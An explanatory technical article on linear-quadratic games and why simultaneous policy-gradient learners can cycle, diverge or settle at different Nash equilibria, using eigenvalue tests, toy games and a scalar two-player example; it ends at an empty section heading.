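# Why independent policy-gradient learners can fail to converge in linear-quadratic games

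## What are linear-quadratic games, and how do agents learn in them by policy gradient?

A linear-quadratic (LQ) game is a model of several decision-makers, called players, who act on a shared system over time. The system responds linearly to their actions, and each player has a cost that is quadratic in the system's state and in that player's own effort. Control theorists have studied such games since at least the early 1970s. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, 2025) lists robotics, autonomous driving and electricity markets among the applications.

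Machine learning researchers began studying LQ games around 2019 for a different reason. The games are simple enough to analyse exactly, yet they contain the main difficulty of learning among several agents, which is that each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too. The learning method considered here is policy gradient, in which an agent repeatedly makes small changes to its policy that lower its own expected cost.

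### Two controllers and one load

*Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* models a person and a robot who move a 100 kg object together. Their forces add. The model tracks position and velocity along two axes, but one axis is enough to see the structure.

Let p be the distance of the object from its target in metres and v its velocity in metres per second, and suppose the two partners choose their forces afresh every tenth of a second. If we ignore friction, a force of u newtons changes the velocity by 0.001u over that interval, so

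p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1 v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.001 (u_1(t) + u_2(t)).

The pair x = (p, v) is the state, which contains everything about the present that matters for the future. The forces u_1 and u_2 are the actions of the person and the robot. Each player chooses its action from the current state using a rule called a policy, which in an LQ game is usually linear, u_i = −K_i x. Each player learns its policy by adjusting the matrix K_i, called its gain. With a gain of (50, 80), for example, the person pushes toward the target with 50 newtons for every metre of distance and brakes with 80 newtons for every metre per second of speed. If the object is at rest two metres from its target, the person pushes with 100 newtons.

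With any number of players N and any number of state variables, the dynamics take the form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + Σ_i B_i u_i(t).

The matrix A describes how the system evolves when nobody acts, and B_i describes how player i's action moves it. Player i pays

J_i = E[ Σ_t ( x(t)ᵀQ_i x(t) + u_i(t)ᵀR_i u_i(t) ) ],

where the sum runs over all future times and the expectation E is over a random starting state. The matrix Q_i sets how much player i minds each kind of deviation from the target, and R_i sets how much it minds its own effort. Both are positive definite, which means that any deviation and any effort cost something.

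The players conflict because their matrices differ. The person may want the object at its target quickly and so put a heavy weight on p², while the robot's designers may have put the weight on v² to keep the movement gentle. Neither player's cost includes the other's effort, so each would like the other to do more of the work. This makes it a general-sum game, in which the players' costs don't have to be either opposed or aligned.

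The same structure fits larger systems. In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025), a driver and an assistance system both apply torque to one steering wheel. The state has six components, including the car's sideways displacement from the centre of the lane, its heading and the angle of the wheel. The driver and the assistance system each have their own quadratic cost.

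### When the costs are finite

Putting the policies u_i = −K_i x into the dynamics gives x(t+1) = Ā x(t), with

Ā = A − Σ_i B_i K_i.

Control theorists call Ā the closed-loop matrix. Its eigenvalues determine whether the state decays to zero. If they all have absolute value below 1, the state shrinks geometrically and the infinite sum in J_i converges. If any has absolute value 1 or more, part of the state never decays. Each Q_i penalises any deviation from zero at every step, so every player's cost is then infinite, at least when the random starting state can point in any direction. The joint gains that make the state decay are called the stabilising policies.

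If neither partner pushes, a load that starts at rest away from the target stays there, and both partners' costs grow without limit. If both use the gain (50, 0), they push in proportion to distance and neither brakes. The load repeatedly overshoots the target, with swings that grow by about half a per cent per step, so the costs are still infinite. If either partner then changes to (50, 80), the swings die out and both costs become finite. Stability depends on both players' gains together, so the same policy can give a player a finite or an infinite cost depending on the other player's policy.

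This link between finite cost and stability holds because every future step has full weight in the cost. *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon, 2026) examines games in which a discount factor γ gives each later step less weight. In a game with one state variable, the discounted cost stays finite as long as the closed-loop multiplier is below 1/√γ in absolute value. With γ = 0.81, this bound is about 1.11, so players can reach an equilibrium with finite costs while the state grows without bound. The games below have no discounting.

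### Equilibrium and the coupled Riccati equations

A player who controlled the system alone could look for the lowest possible cost. With several players no single set of gains is best for everyone, and the usual standard is the feedback Nash equilibrium: gains (K_1, …, K_N) from which no player can lower its own cost by changing its gain alone. In symbols,

J_i(K_1, …, K_i, …, K_N) ≤ J_i(K_1, …, K_i′, …, K_N)

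for every player i and every alternative gain K_i′. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium*, compare the equilibrium only with alternatives that keep the system stable. Without discounting this changes nothing, because a destabilising alternative costs infinity and nobody would choose it.

Nash equilibria can also describe how people act. *CorleoneGame* (2026), a library of game models from biology, includes an experiment by Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019) in which two people move handles joined by a virtual spring toward a common target, each passing through a point that the other does not share. A Nash equilibrium between two optimal controllers describes their movements well.

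To find an equilibrium, hold everyone's gain fixed except player i's. The fixed gains then become part of the environment, and player i faces an ordinary single-agent control problem in which the matrix M_i = A − Σ_{j≠i} B_j K_j takes the place of A. Control theory solved this problem, the linear quadratic regulator, decades ago. The best reply is

K_i = (R_i + B_iᵀP_iB_i)⁻¹ B_iᵀP_i M_i,

where the symmetric matrix P_i satisfies

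P_i = Q_i + K_iᵀR_iK_i + ĀᵀP_iĀ.

xᵀP_i x is player i's future cost when the system is in state x and all players keep their current gains. The equation for P_i splits this into the cost of the present step and the future cost from the next state, Āx. Eliminating K_i from the two equations leaves an equation in P_i alone, called a Riccati equation.

In a game, each player has one such equation, and M_i contains the other players' gains, which depend in turn on those players' P matrices. A stabilising set of gains is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it solves all these coupled Riccati equations.

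The coupling costs a good deal of tractability. For a single agent, under standard conditions, the Riccati equation has one solution that matters, and a simple recursion always arrives at it. For several players the analogous recursion need not settle. In simulations by Salizzoni and colleagues it usually converged to an equilibrium but sometimes went round a cycle of matrices or wandered within bounds. (That is a cycle in a method of calculation, with no learning agents involved.)

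The equilibrium also need not be unique. Games with a single state variable can have several equilibria, and Huang and colleagues give an example with infinitely many, in which the players track fixed non-zero targets. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, knew of no general conditions that guarantee uniqueness beyond the one-variable case. "Convergence to equilibrium" can therefore mean convergence to one of several equilibria with different costs for the players.

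### The gradient and the update

Solving the Riccati equations requires a model of the system and of every agent's preferences. A learning agent instead starts from some gain K_i and improves it step by step. Each step requires the derivative of its cost J_i with respect to K_i.

Suppose player i changes its gain from K_i to K_i + Δ, with Δ small, while the others stay put. In state x its action changes by −Δx, and this has two effects on its cost. The charge for effort at that moment changes by 2(R_iK_ix)ᵀΔx. The next state also shifts, by −B_iΔx, and this changes the cost still to come by −2(B_iᵀP_iĀx)ᵀΔx. Adding the two effects, and summing over all the states that the system passes through, gives the gradient as Mazumdar and colleagues state it:

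∇_i J_i = 2 (R_iK_i − B_iᵀP_iĀ) Σ_K.

The bracket compares the marginal cost of effort with the marginal saving in future cost. The matrix Σ_K = E[Σ_t x(t)x(t)ᵀ] measures how large the state tends to be in each direction, and directions in which it is often large count for more in the gradient. If the starting state varies in every direction, Σ_K is invertible, so the gradient is zero only where the bracket is zero. Setting the bracket to zero gives the best-reply formula above, rearranged. So if every player's gradient is zero at a stabilising set of gains, those gains are a Nash equilibrium, and gradient learners cannot settle anywhere else.

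The other players' gains affect player i's gradient through the system's dynamics (Ā), player i's future costs (P_i) and the states the system visits (Σ_K).

Let n count the rounds of learning, as distinct from the time t inside the system. In each round every player takes a step against its own gradient:

K_i(n+1) = K_i(n) − γ_i ∇_i J_i(K_1(n), …, K_N(n)), for all i at the same time.

Here γ_i is player i's step size, and all gradients are evaluated at the same current set of gains. This joint process is called gradient play. Each agent is an independent learner, meaning that it follows the gradient of its own cost without accounting for how the others are learning. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) uses the same kind of scheme in continuous time and presents it as the extension of a single-agent algorithm.

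### The single-agent result behind the question

The single-agent algorithm comes from *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018). With one player, the update above is ordinary gradient descent on a cost C(K). Before 2018 it was unclear whether this would reach the optimum, even in the limit and with exact gradients, because C is not convex. Gradient descent has standard guarantees for convex functions, whose value halfway between two points never exceeds the larger of the values at those points.

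The regulator breaks this rule even in a small example with two state variables, A = 0 and B the identity matrix, so that Ā = −K. The gain with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) brings any state to zero in two steps, as does the gain with rows (0, 0) and (4, 0), so both have finite cost. Their average, with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), has infinite cost because it doubles the size of the state at every step.

Fazel and colleagues proved that gradient descent still finds the optimum. Their key step is to show that the gap between C(K) and the lowest possible cost is at most a constant λ times the squared size of the gradient, an inequality called gradient domination. A policy far from optimal therefore has a sizeable gradient, so descent cannot stall there.

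The cost goes to infinity at the boundary of the set of stabilising policies, so the gradient can change arbitrarily fast near it, and too large a step could produce a policy that doesn't stabilise the system. The proof handles this with a constant step size that is small enough for the problem and the starting cost. From any stabilising start, the number of steps needed then grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy. The result also extends to agents that have no model of the system and estimate the gradient from simulated runs.

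This made extending the problem to several players an obvious next step. An LQ game is a regulator problem with more than one agent choosing the controls. If the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces an ordinary regulator problem, to which the 2018 theorem applies. The states and actions are continuous, as in robotics, and the coupled Riccati equations give reference answers for checking what the learners find. For these reasons, Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium in N-player General-sum Linear-quadratic Games*, call LQ games a natural benchmark for policy gradient among several agents. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) still describes LQ control as an important benchmark for both the guarantees and the limits of such methods.

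A method's failure on this benchmark is probably more informative than its success, because success with linear dynamics is little evidence that the method will work with neural networks in a complicated environment. Failure is hard to blame on anything except the presence of other learners, and Mazumdar and colleagues proved that it can happen even when the players start close to an equilibrium.

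### Exact gradients, linear policies, independent updates

The set-up contains three simplifying assumptions that readers easily confuse, and they bear on the question in different ways.

Computing ∇_i J_i from its formula requires the system matrices, the distribution of starting states and every player's current gain. A real agent would more likely estimate its gradient. In the procedure of Fazel and colleagues, the agent adds a small random matrix to its gain, runs the system for a while and records the cost. After many repetitions, it averages the random matrices, each weighted by the cost it led to. A player in a game could do the same while the others keep their gains fixed, and it would need to observe only its own costs. Such estimates are noisy, but much of the theory assumes that each player has the exact gradient. This assumption strengthens a negative result, because if players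 fail to converge with exact gradients, estimation noise cannot be the cause.

The linear-feedback assumption restricts players to linear policies. A single agent loses nothing under this restriction, because the optimal policy of the regulator is linear. In a game, when all the other players use linear policies, player i faces a regulator problem and its best reply is again linear. An equilibrium among linear policies therefore remains one even if players may deviate to non-linear policies. But the assumption can exclude other equilibria. Salizzoni and colleagues note that non-linear equilibria might exist and that nobody has a general method for computing them, and Cavalagli and colleagues describe linear feedback as a structural restriction of their work.

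A player is an independent learner if it treats the others' gains as fixed when it computes its step, even if it knows A, every B_j and every current gain exactly.

Another approach is to coordinate the learning. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, did this for zero-sum games, in which there are two players and one's cost is the other's reward. In their algorithms, one player adjusts until it finds its best reply, and then the other takes a step. They chose this order because simultaneous learning makes each player's environment non-stationary, meaning that it keeps changing as the player adapts to it. But someone has to impose the order, and Hambly and colleagues consider simultaneous updates a more realistic model of settings such as online auctions, where no bidder waits for the others to finish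 learning. The person and the robot with their load also update simultaneously. Each computes a step that would lower its own cost if the partner's gain stayed the same, but the partner's gain changes in the same round.

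## Why can players who each reduce their own cost move away from equilibrium?

When several players learn at once, the others' steps can raise a player's cost by more than its own step lowers it.

The balance is easy to calculate when the steps are so small that learning follows a smooth path. A single learner who follows the gradient of a cost f lowers that cost at the rate ‖∇f‖². Its path runs downhill on one surface, so it can never return to a policy it has left, because every earlier policy had a higher cost. With two players, the cost of player 1 changes at the rate

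−‖∇_1 J_1‖² − ⟨∇_2 J_1, ∇_2 J_2⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product (multiply matching entries and add). The term −‖∇_1 J_1‖² comes from player 1's own learning and is never positive. The other term comes from player 2's learning. It contains ∇_2 J_1, the gradient of player 1's cost with respect to player 2's gain, which neither player uses when it computes its step. If player 2 lowers its own cost by moving in a direction that raises player 1's, this term is positive and can outweigh the other. Each player has its own surface, and the other players' steps can carry it uphill.

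### The joint gradient field

Gradient play looks like ordinary gradient descent once we stack all the players' gradients into one object, the joint gradient field:

ω(K_1, …, K_N) = (∇_1 J_1, …, ∇_N J_N).

If K stands for all the players' gains and every player uses the same step size η, a round of learning is K(n+1) = K(n) − η ω(K(n)), where ω collects the gradient of each player's cost with respect to that player's own gains. In gradient descent, ω would be the gradient of a single function. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that this need not be true in a game.

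Second derivatives can show that ω is not the gradient of any smooth function φ. If it were, the order of differentiation wouldn't matter, so the effect of player 2's gain on player 1's gradient would equal the effect of player 1's gain on player 2's gradient. In most games the two effects differ, so no such φ exists. Zhang, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, stress that a shared reward doesn't guarantee this symmetry in practice, because multi-agent systems often assemble the joint update from separate, approximate updates for each agent. The symmetry holds only if the joint update is exactly the gradient of one common objective.

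### The eigenvalue test

Static games are enough to show what can go wrong. Player 1 chooses a number x and pays f_1(x, y), player 2 chooses a number y and pays f_2(x, y), and there is no system to steer. (For the rest of this section, x is a player's choice and not a state.)

The game Jacobian, written Dω, is the matrix of derivatives of the joint gradient field. In a two-player static game its rows are

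(∂²f_1/∂x², ∂²f_1/∂x∂y) and (∂²f_2/∂x∂y, ∂²f_2/∂y²).

The diagonal entries measure how sharply each player's cost curves in its own variable. The off-diagonal entries measure how much each player's gradient changes when the other player moves.

At an equilibrium ω is zero. At a small displacement d from it, ω is therefore approximately Dω d, and one round of learning turns d into (I − η Dω) d. If d points along an eigenvector of Dω with eigenvalue λ, the round simply multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. The displacement shrinks if this factor has absolute value below 1. For λ = α + βi,

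|1 − ηλ|² = 1 − 2ηα + η²(α² + β²).

If α is positive, the displacement shrinks as long as η is below 2α/(α² + β²). *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) states an equivalent bound. If α is zero or negative and λ is not zero, the displacement grows at every step size. So an equilibrium attracts learners who take small enough steps if every eigenvalue of the game Jacobian has a positive real part, and it repels them in some direction if any eigenvalue has a negative real part.

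The imaginary part β of an eigenvalue makes the players' path rotate around the equilibrium. A single learner's path doesn't rotate because its matrix is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues.

### Two games in which learning rotates

Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimize the cost xy, and player 2 chooses y to minimize the cost −xy. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0, because at any other point at least one player could lower its cost without limit by changing only its own variable.

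The joint gradient field is (y, −x). Player 1 lowers x whenever y is positive, and player 2 raises y whenever x is positive. From the point (1, 0), y starts to rise, which makes x fall. Once x is negative, y falls too, and the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium anticlockwise. With continuous learning, its distance from the equilibrium never changes, because x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. Letcher and colleagues compare this with the conservation of energy in mechanics. Player 1's cost changes at the rate x² − y², so it rises during half of every lap even though player 1 always follows its own gradient downhill.

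No single function shared by the players could produce such a path. The integral of ω around one anticlockwise lap of the unit circle is −2π. If ω were the gradient of a function, the integral would be zero, because the function would have the same value at the start and end of the lap.

The eigenvalues of the game Jacobian are ±i, with real part zero. A discrete step takes (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), which multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). The players step along the tangent of their circle and land outside it. *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018) proves that the distance grows at every step, for any schedule of step sizes. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the total growth is limited, but the players still never get closer to the equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial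 Networks* (2018) shows that when the players alternate steps of fixed size, the distance stays bounded but doesn't go to zero.

If each player is also penalized for its own large choices, player 1's cost becomes ½x² + bxy and player 2's becomes ½y² − bxy. The game Jacobian then has rows (1, b) and (−b, 1), with eigenvalues 1 ± bi. In this spiral game, the interaction still makes the players rotate around the equilibrium, but they also move closer to it because the eigenvalues have real part 1. Continuous-time learning therefore converges from any starting point.

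Discrete learning converges only if the step size η is below 2/(1 + b²). With b = 0, the players don't affect each other and any step size below 2 works. The limit falls to 0.2 at b = 3 and to about 0.02 at b = 10, so strong interaction can require very small steps even where the equilibrium is attracting.

Mescheder and colleagues found signs of this in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces artificial samples and another learns to tell them from real data. They trained a small GAN to imitate data in eight clusters, updating both networks simultaneously with gradient steps. After 20,000 steps, the generated samples were still jumping between clusters. Near the equilibrium, most eigenvalues of the game Jacobian lay very close to the imaginary axis, where convergence requires a tiny step size.

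### A game whose equilibrium repels

Suppose the interaction terms have the same sign, with costs ½x² + 2xy for player 1 and ½y² + 2xy for player 2. Each cost is convex in its own player's variable, so either player would converge to its best reply if the other player's variable stayed fixed. The best replies are x = −2y and y = −2x. Both equations hold only at x = y = 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium of this saddle game.

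The rows of the game Jacobian are (1, 2) and (2, 1). Its eigenvalues are 3, in the direction x = y, and −1, in the direction x = −y. Each round of learning multiplies the sum x + y by 1 − 3η and the difference x − y by 1 + η. Since 1 + η is greater than 1 for any positive step size η, the difference grows every round, and the players eventually move away from equilibrium unless they start with x exactly equal to y.

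Each player's best reply to the other's displacement from equilibrium is a displacement twice as large. If y is −1, player 1's best reply is 2, and if x is 2, player 2's best reply is −4. Small gradient steps also tend to move the players away from equilibrium, but more gradually.

The players can appear to converge before they move away from equilibrium. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0.98 with η = 0.1, ten steps bring them to roughly (0.054, 0.002), where x + y is almost zero and x − y is still small. After fifty steps they are at about (1.17, −1.17), further from the equilibrium than where they started.

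The following table gives the players' final distance from the equilibrium divided by their initial distance. In every row, the step size times the number of steps is 10. In the saddle game, the players start with x = −y.

| Step size | Number of steps | Circling game | Spiral game, b = 3 | Saddle game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 9.3 | 9,500 | 3,300 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.6 | 0.005 | 14,000 |
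| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.00007 | 21,000 |

In the circling and spiral games, the players diverge because of the size of their steps. Smaller steps keep the circling players close to their circle, though they still don't converge, and bring the spiralling players to the equilibrium. In the saddle game, the players would diverge even if they learned continuously. Continuous learning would multiply their distance from the equilibrium by about 22,000, and smaller steps only bring the result closer to that figure. Someone who mistakes a saddle for a step-size problem could therefore keep reducing η without ever making the players converge.

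### Is it bad to leave the equilibrium?

The saddle game has a symmetric game Jacobian, so the players' joint path descends a single function, φ = ½x² + ½y² + 2xy. The equilibrium minimizes φ along each axis, but φ decreases away from it along the diagonal x = −y. A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from moving alone, so the players can still move away from it together.

Both players benefit from moving away from equilibrium along the line x = −y, where each player's cost is −1.5x² and falls without limit as they move outwards. Letcher and colleagues discuss a similar game, in which each player's cost is xy, and conclude that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for a learning algorithm in such cases.

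An example from Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, supports this view. Both players pay

(x − 1)²(y + 1)² + (x + 1)²(y − 1)².

There are three Nash equilibria. Each player's cost is 2 at (0, 0), which is a saddle, and 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Learners who drift away from (0, 0) along the diagonal x = y reach one of the other two equilibria, where both players have lower costs. The example also shows the limits of gradient domination, the property behind the single-agent theorem of Fazel and colleagues. Each player's cost satisfies it in that player's own variable, and so, according to Chao and Etesami, do the costs in LQ games with several players. Gradient domination ensures that every point with zero gradients is a Nash equilibrium, but not that every Nash equilibrium is attracting.

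Leaving a saddle isn't always an improvement. If we add 3y² to player 1's cost and 3x² to player 2's in the saddle game, the gradients, the equilibrium and the learning path stay the same, because neither player controls the term added to its own cost. But both costs are now zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the equilibrium is the best possible outcome for both players. Gradient play still leaves it, and on the line x = −y each player's cost is now 1.5x², which grows without limit. We can't tell from repulsion whether the players would be better off elsewhere, because the parts of their costs that determine this need not appear in ω.

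### When does an equilibrium repel?

When two players each choose one number, the game Jacobian has rows (a, b) and (c, d). Both eigenvalues have positive real parts exactly when a + d > 0 and ad > bc. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) gives this condition with the opposite signs. At a Nash equilibrium where each player's cost curves upwards in that player's own variable, a and d are positive, so only the second inequality can fail. The equilibrium repels if the product of the interactions, bc, exceeds the product of the players' own curvatures, ad, as in the saddle game, where bc is 4 and ad is 1.

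If b and c have opposite signs, bc is negative and the equilibrium is attracting, as in the spiral game and in zero-sum games generally. Rotation therefore prevents an equilibrium from becoming a saddle, but it requires discrete learners to take smaller steps.

Changing the players' relative learning speeds doesn't make a saddle of this kind stable. If player 2 learns τ times as fast as player 1, the second row of the game Jacobian becomes (τc, τd). This multiplies both ad and bc by τ, so whichever was larger stays larger. For the same reason, if a Nash equilibrium attracts two players who each choose a single number at one ratio of speeds, it attracts them at every ratio. But Chasnov and colleagues note that this second guarantee fails when players choose vectors. The gains in an LQ game usually have several entries, so the learners' relative speed can affect whether they converge.

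### The general results

In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) proved the results that extend to any number of players with smooth costs. They call a Nash equilibrium non-degenerate if each player's cost curves upwards in every direction that player controls and the game Jacobian is invertible. In nearly all smooth games, every Nash equilibrium is non-degenerate.

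A non-degenerate Nash equilibrium either attracts gradient play or is a strict saddle, which attracts it in some directions and repels it in others. It can't repel in every direction, and the proof of this takes only a few lines. The sum of the eigenvalues of a matrix equals the sum of its diagonal entries. At such an equilibrium the diagonal entries of the game Jacobian are the players' own curvatures, which are all positive, so at least one eigenvalue must have a positive real part. (With three or more variables, an invertible game Jacobian could also have a pair of purely imaginary eigenvalues. This borderline case fits neither description, but almost any small change in the costs removes it.)

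Their main theorem assumes that the game Jacobian never stretches a vector by more than a factor of L and that every player's step size is below 1/L. Under these assumptions, the starting points from which gradient play converges to a strict saddle form a set of measure zero. A starting point chosen at random, even from a tiny ball around the equilibrium, therefore has zero probability of being in that set.

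In the saddle game this exceptional set is the line x = y. In general it is more complicated, and the proof builds it in stages. Near a strict saddle, the points from which learners stay nearby lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so the surface has no volume. Learners who start elsewhere can converge to the saddle only if some later step puts them on this surface. Because the steps are below 1/L, a round of learning never sends two different joint policies to the same place, and it can be run backwards smoothly. Running a round backwards therefore turns a set without volume into another such set. Combining the sets for every number of rounds and every saddle still gives a set without volume.

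The argument needs some extra care in LQ games, because the cost is so steep near the boundary of the set of stabilising policies that no such bound L exists.

Noise in the gradient estimates doesn't help learners reach an equilibrium that is a strict saddle. Mazumdar and colleagues showed that the probability of converging to a strict saddle is zero when the estimates are correct on average and their errors have bounded variance and at least some minimum strength in every direction. The result assumes that the players' choices stay within bounds and that they share a schedule of shrinking step sizes whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. In the saddle game, players who begin exactly on the line x = y would reach the equilibrium with exact gradients, but the first random error almost certainly moves them off the line. A slight bias in the estimates shouldn't make much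 difference either, because small changes in the costs don't turn an attracting non-degenerate equilibrium into a saddle, or a saddle into an attracting one.

Learning can also settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimize x² + 2xy + ½y², and player 2 chooses y to minimize the negative of this. Both gradients are zero at x = y = 0, but if x stays at 0, player 2's cost is −½y², so any move away from y = 0 would lower it. Learning still spirals into the origin, because the game Jacobian, with rows (2, 2) and (−2, −1), has two eigenvalues with real part ½. When player 2 moves away, player 1 moves x towards −y, which reverses player 2's gradient and brings y back to 0.

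The result depends on the learning speeds. If player 2 learns more than twice as fast as player 1, it moves away from the equilibrium before player 1's response takes effect. Chasnov and colleagues proved that for two players with one variable each, some ratio of speeds destabilises every such point. *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (2026), a paper on learners whose possible movements are restricted, treats the eigenvalue test as a test of the joint learning process, so the test doesn't show whether each player has chosen well. In LQ games this isn't in doubt, because zero gradients at a stabilising set of gains always imply a Nash equilibrium.

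Finally, learning may never settle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which players who always choose the best reply to their opponents' past play never reach the Nash equilibrium. For gradient play, Mazumdar and colleagues point to the Van der Pol oscillator, a classic model of self-sustaining oscillation, which arises when player 1's cost is −xy and player 2's is xy − ½(1 − x²)y². With continuous learning, every path that starts away from the origin approaches the same closed loop, called a limit cycle. In the circling game, by contrast, each starting distance has its own circle, and adding a small cost on large choices makes every path spiral into the equilibrium.

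Gradient play can produce almost any behaviour in the same way. Take any smooth rule for how n numbers change over time, and assign each number to a player whose cost is minus the integral, with respect to that number, of the number's rate of change. Gradient play then follows the rule exactly. Mazumdar and colleagues mention a three-player game that reproduces the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Any guarantee about where learning ends therefore requires more structure than smooth costs. In a potential game, for example, whenever one player alone deviates, a single shared function changes by the same amount as that player's cost, so gradient play decreases this function and cannot cycle.

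## What happens in the smallest game, with one state variable and two players?

When a single number describes the state and each player's action is also a single number, each policy is one number too. A pair of policies is then a point in the plane, and ordinary algebra is enough to find every equilibrium and to see which of them gradient play can reach. Take the system

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t), with u_i = −k_i x.

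Lowercase k denotes a scalar gain. Each player weights the squared state by q and their own squared effort by 1, and the state starts at x = 1.

Every step multiplies the state by c = a − k_1 − k_2, so at time t the state is cᵗ and player i pays (q + k_i²)c²ᵗ. The policies are stabilising if |c| is below 1, which confines them to a diagonal strip of the plane. There the geometric series adds up to

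J_i = (q + k_i²) / (1 − c²).

The numerator contains only player i's own effort, while the denominator depends on both players' gains.

In the example below, a = 2 and q = 5/16. If neither player acts, any deviation doubles at every step. For it to die out, the sum of the two gains must be between 1 and 3.

### Three equilibria

The derivative of player i's cost with respect to its own gain is

∂J_i/∂k_i = 2 [k_i(1 − c²) − c(q + k_i²)] / (1 − c²)²,

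which is zero when

k_i(1 − c²) = c(q + k_i²).

*Nash equilibria in scalar discrete-time linear quadratic games* (Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) starts from the same condition, whose stabilising solutions are the Nash equilibria, as in every LQ game.

For a fixed c, the condition is the quadratic equation ck_i² − (1 − c²)k_i + cq = 0 in k_i. Both players' gains satisfy the same equation because their costs have the same form, so the gains are either equal or the two different roots.

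Suppose the players' gains are the two different roots of this quadratic. Their product is then q, and their sum is (1 − c²)/c, which is 1/c − c. By the definition of c, their sum is also a − c, so c = 1/a. With a = 2 and q = 5/16, c is 1/2 and the gains add up to 3/2, so they must be 5/4 and 1/4. Either player can have the larger gain, which makes two equilibria.

If the gains are equal, c = 2 − 2k, and the condition becomes 16k³ − 48k² + 19k + 5 = 0. The roots are about −0.18, 0.711 and 2.47. Only k ≈ 0.711 stabilises the system.

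| Gains (k_1, k_2) | Multiplier c | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5/4, 1/4) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| (0.711, 0.711) | 0.578 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| (1/4, 5/4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

At the unequal equilibria, one player provides most of the control. Its gain of 5/4 would stabilise the system even if the other player did nothing, because 2 − 5/4 is below 1. The other player's cost is a fifth as large, and its gain couldn't stabilise the system alone. At the symmetric equilibrium, neither player's gain could stabilise the system alone.

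The symmetric equilibrium has a lower total cost than the others and divides it more evenly, but the players could do better together. If both used a gain of about 0.82, each would have a cost of only 1.13. This is not an equilibrium, because either player could then reduce its own cost by lowering its gain.

The unequal equilibria exist only if the system is unstable enough. The quadratic with sum a − 1/a and product q has two different real roots when a − 1/a is greater than 2√q, which for positive a means

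a > √q + √(q + 1).

With q = 5/16 the threshold is about 1.70. Below it, the symmetric equilibrium is the only one. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *On Two-Player Scalar Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Games*, prove a version of this condition that also covers discounted costs. (They write u = +kx, so their equilibrium gains have the opposite sign.)

They also prove that, for players with identical costs, the order of the costs in the table holds whenever all three equilibria exist. Each player does best at the equilibrium where it contributes least and worst at the one where it contributes most. For players who put different weights on the state, they compare the equilibria numerically, and the middle equilibrium has the lowest total cost in every game they tried.

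### Which equilibria attract the learners?

At an equilibrium, the diagonal entry in player i's row of the game Jacobian is 2(1 − c² + q + k_i²)/(1 − c²)², and the off-diagonal entry is 2(2ck_i + q + k_i²)/(1 − c²)².

At the symmetric equilibrium, the Jacobian of the players' gradients has rows of about (6.70, 7.41) and (7.41, 6.70). Its eigenvalues are about 14.1, in the direction where both gains change by the same amount, and −0.71, in the direction where one gain rises as the other falls. Because the eigenvalues have opposite signs, this equilibrium is a saddle. At (5/4, 1/4), the rows are about (9.33, 11.11) and (2.22, 4.00), and the eigenvalues are about 12.3 and 1.03. Both are positive, so the unequal equilibria attract the learners if the step size is below about 0.16.

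This happens because each player's effort substitutes for the other's. Suppose player 2 lowers its gain by 0.01 from the symmetric equilibrium. The state then decays more slowly, which makes effort more worthwhile for player 1, whose best reply is to raise its gain by about 0.011. Effort is now less worthwhile for player 2, whose best reply is 0.012 below where it began, and the gap keeps widening. At an unequal equilibrium, if the low-gain player makes the same cut, the high-gain player's best reply is to add 0.012. But the low-gain player's best reply to that is only 0.0066 below its equilibrium gain, so the disturbance dies out.

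By the same algebra, a symmetric equilibrium in other games of this kind is a saddle when the interaction outweighs the player's own curvature, that is, when 2ck > 1 − c². The equilibrium condition reduces this to k² > q. Cavalagli and colleagues prove that k² exceeds q exactly when the unequal equilibria exist. So as a increases past 1.70, the symmetric equilibrium stops attracting learners just as the two unequal ones appear.

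Their stability result applies to players who repeatedly switch to their best reply, and they caution that it may not hold for other learning rules. It does hold for gradient play in this game, because stability under both rules depends on whether the product of the two interactions exceeds the product of the two curvatures.

### How the starting gains decide who does the work

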